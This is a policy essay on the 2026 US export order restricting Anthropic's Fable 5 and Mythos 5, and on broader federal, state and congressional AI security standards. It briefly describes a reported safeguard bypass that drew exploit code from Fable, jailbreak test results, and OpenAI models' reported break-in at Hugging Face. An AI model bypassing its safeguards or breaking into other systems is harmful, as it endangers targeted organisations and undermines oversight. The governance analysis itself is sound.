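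Anthropic's first statement made the finding sound smaller than it was by leaving out the exploit code. The company calls the behavior a borderline case of routine defensive work, but its later list of what Fable should block includes exploit development among the high-risk uses. The safeguards therefore seem to have let through something they were meant to stop, even if it gave attackers nothing new.

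### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, for organizations on a government-approved list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter also allowed foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic to use it. Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards, but restricting a model to known customers is itself a safeguard.

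The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change".

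Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, the answer comes instead from Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, the classifier did little to limit what an attacker could get from this technique. Its main value would be in preventing anything worse that the technique might have led to.

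Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the first letter.

### Export law as a way to impose requirements

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular export, which takes effect without a public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude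 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June.

The letter gave a legal reason but not the facts behind it. It warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order covered foreign nationals from every country, although the regulation Lutnick cited covers users from a defined set of countries. The letter also didn't explain which military uses the models would enable.

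A harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably count as an export. But a customer who queries the model online never sees the weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

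The department could reply that foreign laboratories can use the answers to imitate the model through distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unpersuasive, because people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory in which some answers, such as information needed to build cyberattack tools, are themselves controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign access would also require showing that the filters can't reliably block them, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

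Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

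Legal or not, an export license is a strange remedy for a weak safeguard. The order would have let American criminals keep using Fable, and a jailbreak works just as well for them. But the order shut out defenders in allied countries and some of the Anthropic researchers who might have fixed the safeguard. It worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones.

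R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That may be true of models whose weights have been downloaded, but it seems too strong for a model that runs on its developer's servers, since Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. The argument has three premises.

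*The safeguards on every deployed model can be bypassed somehow.* The evidence for this is good. CNAS, which is friendlier to government intervention, agrees that all models are vulnerable in principle, because they learn when to refuse from examples and never learn the boundary perfectly. But some safeguards are harder to bypass than others. CNAS reports that in January 2026 an Anthropic defense withstood 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, although testers found narrower ones. A standard could require that level of resistance rather than perfection.

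The evidence only partly supports the claim that the order treated one narrow bypass as enough. The Amazon report clearly started the events that led to the order, and the bypass was narrow by Anthropic's tests. But officials gave two further reasons: the model behind the safeguards was unusually capable, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pause. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not reach Mythos's level.

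Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. No such evaluation is public. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, so any new test of the bypass must have been quick.

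*Applied to every developer, the rule would halt new releases.* This is true if any bypass, however narrow, leads to a recall. The claim is less certain if the rule covers only Mythos-level models whose developers won't act on a report. A developer could comply with this milder rule by promptly repairing each reported bypass, which would be expensive but wouldn't stop all releases. However, Anthropic could not know that it faced the milder rule, because nobody had written either one down.

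### The government's case

The government had a reasonable argument that the same bypass is more dangerous on a stronger model. A jailbreak that unlocks one blocked task in a hundred is a nuisance on a weak model, but on a model that can break into well-defended systems, that one task could be enough for a serious attack. A narrow bypass may also lead to a broader one, and officials can't learn overnight how much more it would unlock.

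Anthropic's own descriptions support this concern. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It had kept the previous Mythos model from the public since April because the safeguards weren't ready.

Officials also wanted time to harden the government's own defenses. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until that was done, perhaps within a few weeks. Executive Order 14409 is also meant to give defenders this kind of head start.

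The argument is weakest in linking the dangerous ability to this particular bypass. On the public evidence, the bypass unlocked nothing that weaker models couldn't already do. The argument about time also fits poorly with how the episode ended. The controls lasted 18 days, and in the reported letters Lutnick justified lifting them by citing Anthropic's safeguards and commitments, without saying that federal defenses were ready. If the government needed several more weeks, it could have asked for them when Anthropic first gave notice of the launch.

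### Can an order to one company be a standard?

An order to a single company can apply a standard, as when a car safety agency recalls one model for failing a crash test. But the requirement has to exist apart from the order, and it should cover every product of the same kind. Companies need to know the requirement before they act, and a second tester should get the same result for the same product.

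Lutnick's letter named only two models, both from one company. The official who spoke to Axios went further, saying that anything "at Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration. That could be the start of a rule, but an anonymous remark to a reporter doesn't bind anyone or define the level. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had "evaluated all models against the same standard" (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked what criteria it would use to restore access.

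Anthropic had no prior notice of the requirement either, and before the launch it could not have looked up how strong Fable's safeguards had to be. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. Developers cannot learn from this statement which safeguards would prevent such limits.

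Another tester couldn't repeat the decision either. A laboratory could check Anthropic's claim that the new classifier stops the reported technique 99% of the time, but it wouldn't know whether 95% would have been enough or how many other techniques to try. Spencer Fane found no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic's draft scale would be easier to repeat, but the company drafted it after the dispute. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably count as zero capability gain and so be rated level 0. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but people outside the company should decide how to measure the gain and who does the scoring.

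By comparison, China's published rules of 2023 require public AI services that can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before they operate, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. By April 2025, 346 services had filed. The rules include political censorship that American companies would reject, so a rule can be general and announced in advance and still be bad. But such rules let a company find out what it must do before it launches.

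### Later releases

The best comparison for Fable is GPT-5.5, an earlier model that stayed on sale after the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for it in April. That jailbreak was a much broader bypass than the one Anthropic described. The official explained the difference in treatment by saying that other models were less capable than Mythos. CAISI's July scores only partly support this, since GPT-5.5 was well behind the earlier Mythos model at building attacks on browsers but slightly ahead on hard hacking exercises.

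The government followed a different procedure for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, and asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first such request to an American developer before a release. About 20 approved companies got access. According to Fortune, the model had found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but produced no working attack, so it stayed below OpenAI's own "critical" level.

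OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, after tests by CAISI and meetings with officials. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" for a release. Yet when the controls on Fable ended, Lutnick had said that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). No specific bypass was reported to have prompted the request to OpenAI, and no required level of robustness for GPT-5.6 was published.

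GPT-6 Astra, which did reach OpenAI's critical level, would have been a clearer test of the supposed rule about Mythos-level models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the release, strengthened the safeguards and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It then judged the safeguards sufficient under its own framework.

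On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI has other safeguards that may block the answer or flag the account. Still, if any narrow bypass were enough for a recall, these results would have kept Astra off the market. There is no public sign that the Commerce Department sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Officials may have examined Astra under the August framework, but they have not published a result or the strength of safeguards they would have required.

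## Whether security standards and deregulation conflict

In June 2025, Lutnick promised both to hold commercial AI to national security standards and to free innovators from standards. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar claim after a White House meeting in September 2026, saying there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The argument that the two aims do conflict has three premises:

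1. A security standard matters only if it changes what some developer does.
2. Changing what a developer does against its interest takes compulsion.
3. Deregulation rules out compulsion.

The argument also depends on the assumption that security requires changes developers would rather avoid. If all of its assumptions are true, the government has to choose between effective standards and deregulation.

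### Federal policy since January 2025

President Biden's order of October 2023 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems" (White House) and required developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. This ended the reporting duty without replacing it, but testing continued under voluntary agreements.

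The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the administration's main deregulatory document, but it still relied on some compulsion. It called for voluntary national security testing by developers with CAISI, but it also treated export controls and national security screening as essential tools, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* summarizes the three executive orders issued with the plan. One sped up the building of data centers, another promoted exports of American AI, and the third required agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality", which is a product requirement for anyone who wants to sell to them.

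In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order placed no requirements on developers. It also couldn't cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

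The White House followed in March 2026 with a framework for legislation. The framework urged Congress to override state laws on AI development and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new AI regulator. It also called for national security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand the risks of frontier models and to consult developers about those risks. Developers would have had to do very little. In June, Executive Order 14409 went further by inviting them to hand over their strongest models early, but they could still refuse.

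On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord. The companies promised to set up internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to keep the models from hacking other systems. They also promised to hire an independent auditor and have a committee of each company's board read the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

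The auditor assesses whether a company's own controls work, so two companies with very different controls could both get a clean report. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. But Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

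The accord might place a slight legal obligation on the companies as well as a moral one, because the Federal Trade Commission could take action against a company that announced an outside audit and never had one. However, when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

### Standards that change what buyers do

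A test result can improve security even if the developer does nothing. CAISI's first report on DeepSeek imposed no requirements on the company, but a bank that read it could pick a model that was harder to hijack. Early access for defenders under Executive Order 14409 can improve security in a similar way.

A standard can therefore matter even if it doesn't change what developers do, because it can influence buyers. But there is little public evidence that buyers have acted on CAISI's findings, and they can't act on most of what it has learned about American models because they never see those results.

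The premise is closer to the truth for Lutnick's promise that the systems themselves would be secure. A careful buyer can avoid a badly protected model, but only the developer can guard the original weights or strengthen the safeguards on its own service. Criminals also buy access to models, and publishing a model's high score on hacking tests could attract them.

### What developers gain by cooperating

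Developers might meet a voluntary standard in return for benefits such as help with security, government contracts, relief from state laws or protection from blame.

Help with security is the easiest benefit to demonstrate. Even without a legal requirement, OpenAI wanted to know about the flaws that outside researchers found in ChatGPT Agent. Developers also don't want their model weights stolen. Companies and the government have much the same goals for protecting models, though the government may want more protection than a company would pay for.

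The prospect of a contract does not always persuade a company to accept the government's conditions. Anthropic risked its Pentagon agreement rather than give up two restrictions in its terms of use.

Protection from blame could become more valuable as lawsuits increase. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reported. Following a recognized standard would help a company in court but would not guarantee a win. Congress would have to pass a law to give firmer protection.

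Relief from state laws also depends on Congress, and the bills that offer it would impose federal duties in return. The prospect of relief therefore gives developers a reason to accept binding federal rules, but it is little evidence that they would act voluntarily.

Some developers have taken costly steps to restrain themselves anyway, without being compelled to. OpenAI halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns the day before it signed the accord. In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

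But the companies themselves decided which steps to take, when to take them and when to stop. They have also made worse choices. The New York Times reported, for example, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security for months before the Hugging Face break-in. A national security standard has to apply even to the developer that benefits least from it, and even when complying is hardest.

Competition can also make a binding rule necessary even when every developer wants the same outcome. Suppose two developers could each wait a month before releasing a model. If both wait, each gains 3, because the industry is safer and neither loses customers. If neither waits, each gets 0. If only one waits, it loses 8 and its rival gains 6. Each developer is better off not waiting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 3.

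A law that made both companies wait would leave both better off. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made roughly this case in November, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). On this view, a legal mandate is needed, but it wouldn't necessarily go against the companies' interests.

### Compulsion without licensing

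The administration has combined deregulation with compulsion. While rejecting mandatory licensing, it made political neutrality a condition of federal sales and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. It also excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain and used export law to restrict two models, with criminal penalties for violations.

The only kind of compulsion the administration has avoided in practice is a general rule, published in advance, that every developer must meet before release. One could still argue that security standards conflict with deregulation by treating the administration's other compulsory measures as lapses that real deregulation would have ruled out, but the administration hasn't followed that stricter policy.

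In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States builds up "regulatory debt" when it governs a new technology with laws written for other purposes. This resembles the "technical debt" that programmers build up when they ship quick fixes that make later changes harder. The June order fits this description well, because officials used an export law to address their worry about a weak safeguard.

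A written standard would also restrain officials. If one had existed when Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic could have pointed to a passing result. Companies that favor deregulation mostly want to know what they may do and to be left alone when they do it. A clear binding rule can give them more of both than a voluntary scheme backed by export letters.

Congress could also require the test without letting anyone block a release because of the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines such a proposal, in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute points out that the strength of this requirement depends on CAISI's capacity. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each test takes one team three weeks. That is 90 weeks of work,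 which two teams could barely finish in a year if the releases were evenly spaced. If four developers each released a model in the same three weeks, two of the models would probably go out untested.

### State laws

While the federal government relied on voluntary steps, some states passed binding rules on the same risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

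SB 53 requires a developer to write its own framework, and the state can penalize the developer for not following it. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require an outside test. The framework must describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards. This gives NIST's voluntary guidelines a small legal role in California, though a developer could explain that it considered them and did something else.

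New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois has a frontier safety law as well.

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, reports on new models, incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force |
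| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Published framework and audits twice a year | $1 million per day | Draft for discussion |

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in these laws. California's definition of a serious incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI reported the incident to the European Union's AI regulators, while recent assessments suggest that American state laws are poorly suited to such events. An American developer that sells in Europe may therefore have to tell European regulators more about a security incident than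 it must tell any government in the United States.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would combine federal duties with pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), states would lose the power to regulate the development of models for three years but could still regulate their use. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general would help enforce the federal version.

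In return, large developers would have to publish how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the draft defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They would also have to explain how they protect their weights and handle the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft calls for audits every six months.

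One bill can set a tougher standard and still reduce regulation overall. The draft is stricter on safety than SB 53 because it adds audits and a fine that could reach $365 million over a year. It is also deregulatory because developers would follow one set of rules for building models instead of the dozens they might otherwise face.

Critics objected to the exchange itself. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the present "floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". A floor lets states add stricter rules to the federal minimum, which a ceiling forbids. Carson's point is strongest if Congress moves slowly. Three years is a long time to ban new state rules when models change every few months, and there would be no state standard to fall back on if the federal one proved too weak.

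On 23 July, Obernolte and a bipartisan group introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the earlier draft. Its requirements vary with the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee held its own bipartisan talks in September. OpenAI was the most supportive of the developers (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). None of this had become law by early December.

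### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under this law, the government could block the training or release of a model. Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

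This was a change from Anthropic's earlier caution about regulation. In a June essay, Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early laws could easily have added paperwork without reducing danger. That is still a good argument against detailed rules for risks that nobody can measure yet, but it is much less persuasive for hacking, which testers can measure more directly.

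David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He wrote that it imposes fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" and doesn't work "for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A hypothetical cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, 1% for one with $500 million, and 50% for a startup with $10 million. Reliable estimates of what a rule for frontier models would cost are scarce.

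Whether small firms would pay these costs depends on whom the standards cover. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June proposal applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A hospital that adapts a small model for its own records would be far below those thresholds. If the November plan keeps those thresholds, Sacks's objection about small custom models mostly fails.

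Sacks's objection is still partly right. A growing company would face the full cost as soon as it passed $500 million, just when it was starting to compete with the leaders. Exempting small companies also leaves a gap. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Covering those models would reduce the danger but make Sacks's objection much stronger.

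Regulatory capture can also happen through the choice of rules. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators inside the company, so a law requiring them would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. However, Amodei also proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, far longer than Anthropic's own 14 days. Suspicion of the big laboratories extends beyond Sacks's side of politics. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' motives matter less if Congress sets the thresholds and a third party writes the tests.

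### What a delay costs

A review before release delays a developer less if work on the next model can continue during it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and keeps working during reviews. With a 30-day review, every model goes on sale a month late, but a new one still arrives every 60 days. With a 90-day review, the developer finishes the next model before each one goes on sale, so customers are always using a model at least one generation behind the developer's newest.

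A permanent delay still costs a developer money. If better models raise its sales by 8% a month, a one-month delay lowers its sales at any given time by about 7%, and a three-month delay lowers them by about 21%. The loss would be smaller if every competitor had to wait too, because fewer customers would have a better alternative.

Foreign competitors wouldn't have to wait for an American review. CAISI measured a four-month American lead in hacking ability over the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If a review held back American models and nothing else changed, a 30-day wait would use up about a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day wait about three quarters. The lead is in models that customers can buy. During the review, the American laboratories would still have the stronger models internally, and the government and selected defenders could use them.

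A wait between generations slows development more, because the delays accumulate. Suppose a laboratory needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the last one, which allows about three generations a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce that to 2.7, a 60-day wait to two, and a 90-day wait to 1.7. These figures overstate the effect, since older models could keep helping during the wait.

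Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Investors seemed less worried. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly because the price had recently fallen below what investors paid when the company went public, but it doesn't suggest that they expected the delay to ruin Anthropic.

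### Open-weight developers

For developers of open-weight models, the content of a standard might be a bigger problem than delay. Although they can wait 30 days like other developers, they can't promise to repair a bypass within three days on computers they don't control, or prevent users from training away a model's refusals. A binding standard for safeguards would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model above the threshold.

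A ban on open-weight models might be justified for a model that can take over a well-defended network. It would also remove a product that many businesses want because they can run it on their own computers and keep their data private. If the ban covered only American developers, those businesses might choose a Chinese model instead, which would hurt American companies without keeping the ability from attackers. The administration has avoided this problem by exempting open models from its August framework, but the exemption weakens security.

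A rule that covered only capability tests would be much easier for open-weight developers to meet, since they could give the government a model a month before publishing it.

### The commercial case for one trusted test

Standards can also help innovators if one test replaces many. Suppose 20 banks are considering buying the same model, and each would spend $100,000 checking whether attackers can hijack it, for a total of $2 million. If they all trusted one independent test that cost $500,000, they would save $1.5 million, and the developer would answer one set of questions instead of up to 20.

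A little-known developer would gain most from a public test result. A bank may buy from OpenAI because of its reputation, but a startup has to prove that its product is safe, and it usually can't afford 20 separate inspections. A public result would let it compete by showing customers evidence of safety. Sacks predicts the opposite, and both effects could be real. A voluntary test helps a small firm when a customer wants proof, but a mandatory one is a burden if no customer has asked for it.

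A recognized test might also help exports, since foreign buyers could rely on it. But some buyers worry about the American government as well as hackers, and a certificate from an office whose staff report to the White House may not reassure them.

Some experience supports this argument. FedRAMP already spares agencies from repeating each other's checks. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic came a month after Claude's authorization, though Anthropic's earlier defense work probably mattered too. But there is generally little evidence that AI standards help innovation, and Lane found no shared method for measuring their effect on it.

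A test saves money only if people accept the result. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk despite its clearances, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 although CAISI's testers reportedly thought highly of its safeguards. A developer has less reason to pay for the government's tests if it can pass them and still suddenly lose its market. The commercial case for testing would require officials to commit to accepting a passing result unless new evidence appeared. Congress could make that commitment binding.

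### After the midterm elections

In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal AI regulation was "almost unimaginable this year". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called consensus "elusive". Democrats then won both houses in the November elections, and Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that they take control in January.

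The president still opposes federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for light regulation, since heavier bills wouldn't survive. The obvious bargain would give Trump the pre-emption of state laws he has wanted since 2025 and give Democrats binding duties for the largest developers. The Obernolte–Trahan draft offered this trade, and House Democrats opposed it within hours. With their own majority, they have less reason to accept pre-emption, without which Trump has little reason to sign a bill.

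The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January.

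## Who writes the standard, who tests and who decides

A security standard, whether binding or voluntary, needs someone to write the requirement, someone to test models against it, someone to decide what follows from the result, and someone to check the tester. Writing the requirement is partly political because it includes choosing how much danger to accept. Testing takes technical skill. Deciding takes legal authority, or at least the power to withhold a contract. Checking the tester mostly takes independence, because a checker who would be embarrassed by the tester's mistakes is less likely to report them.

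| Job | Classified hacking tests | The Center's unclassified work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirement | The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build the benchmark, and the NSA director sets the threshold | The Center writes methods and guidelines, but nobody has set a pass mark |
| Testing | The order names no single tester | The Center, under voluntary agreements |
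| Deciding what follows | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Developers, buyers, or an agency with legal powers |
| Checking the tester | The order names nobody | Nobody regularly, though outsiders can comment on draft methods |

The Commerce Department has a small part in the classified tests. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft of Executive Order 14409 left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations, and the signed version added the Secretary. But the order has a separate list of officials for the NSA director to consult on the "determination", and Commerce isn't on it. Commerce, which includes the government's measurement agency, can therefore comment on how the test works but has no assured say when the NSA applies it.

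### The NSA director's two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists objected in October 2026 that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It argued that without outside validation, there is nobody with the right technical expertise to catch errors.

Such an error could be as simple as a bug in the grading software that fails a model on ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks, whatever the model does. If the threshold for designation were 50%, a model that actually solves 54% of such tasks would score about 49% and escape designation. That score is plausible, so the people who built the benchmark would have no particular reason to look for a bug.

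Still, the same agency often sets a standard and applies it. The Food and Drug Administration decides what evidence a drug needs and whether a company has supplied it, and NHTSA writes the car safety standards and checks cars against them. According to Tech Policy Press, those fields have some combination of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review, and the order lacks this. On that view, the main problem is that nobody checks the NSA's work, and having one secret office set the threshold and another make the designation wouldn't solve it.

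As a remedy, the federation proposes using federally funded research and development centers. These research organizations work for a sponsoring agency under a long-term agreement, and a university or nonprofit often runs them. The Pentagon would designate qualified centers to assess models. The federation names MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP.

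The centers' independence from developers' money is useful, but it doesn't address the main worry about the NSA, which doesn't depend on developers' fees either. The centers do depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so an assessor that found the benchmark badly built would be criticizing its own customer. Even so, a second team would probably notice an ordinary grading bug, and an NSA director who disagreed with the team would have to overrule a written assessment. Those are real improvements, although the same director would still set the threshold and decide who had crossed it.

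The federation wants published criteria for trusted partners, and would have NIST consult the directors of the NSA and CISA on them. A rural electricity cooperative could then check whether it qualified and, if officials turned it down, cite the criteria to dispute the decision. Publishing criteria is the easier half of the proposal because it needs no new assessor and reveals nothing about the tests.

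### The case for keeping the jobs together

The federation admits that an extra assessor takes time and money. It considers both manageable because the centers it names already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That is probably right about the money, but the added time is harder to manage because the order sets no limit on how long the first round of tests may take. If transferring the model and writing up the results added ten days, the developer could wait ten days longer for the government's 30-day period to begin.

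The need for secrecy is another argument for having a single agency do the testing. With each additional assessor, more people know the test tasks, some of which may use unpatched software flaws, and there may be another copy of an unreleased model to guard.

Experts are also scarce. Few people can write a very hard hacking exercise, and the same people are usually best at judging whether a model solved it or cheated. A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, reports that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. An agency that has hired a dozen such people may not want to divide them among three teams.

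These are good reasons to let the same people write and run the tests, but much weaker reasons to leave the tests unchecked. An inspector with a clearance could rerun a few finished assessments each year inside the NSA's building, months after the models went on sale, without delaying a launch or taking secrets out of the building. A rerun with the same software would repeat the grading bug, so the inspector would also have to grade some answers by hand.

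### The Center's budget and independence

The Center is an obvious candidate to test models or to check other testers, but it is small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The federation estimates that evaluating models that companies have already trained costs millions of dollars a year in computing. If the Center spent $3 million on computing, the remaining $7 million would pay for 28 employees at $250,000 each.

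The Center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as its acting director.

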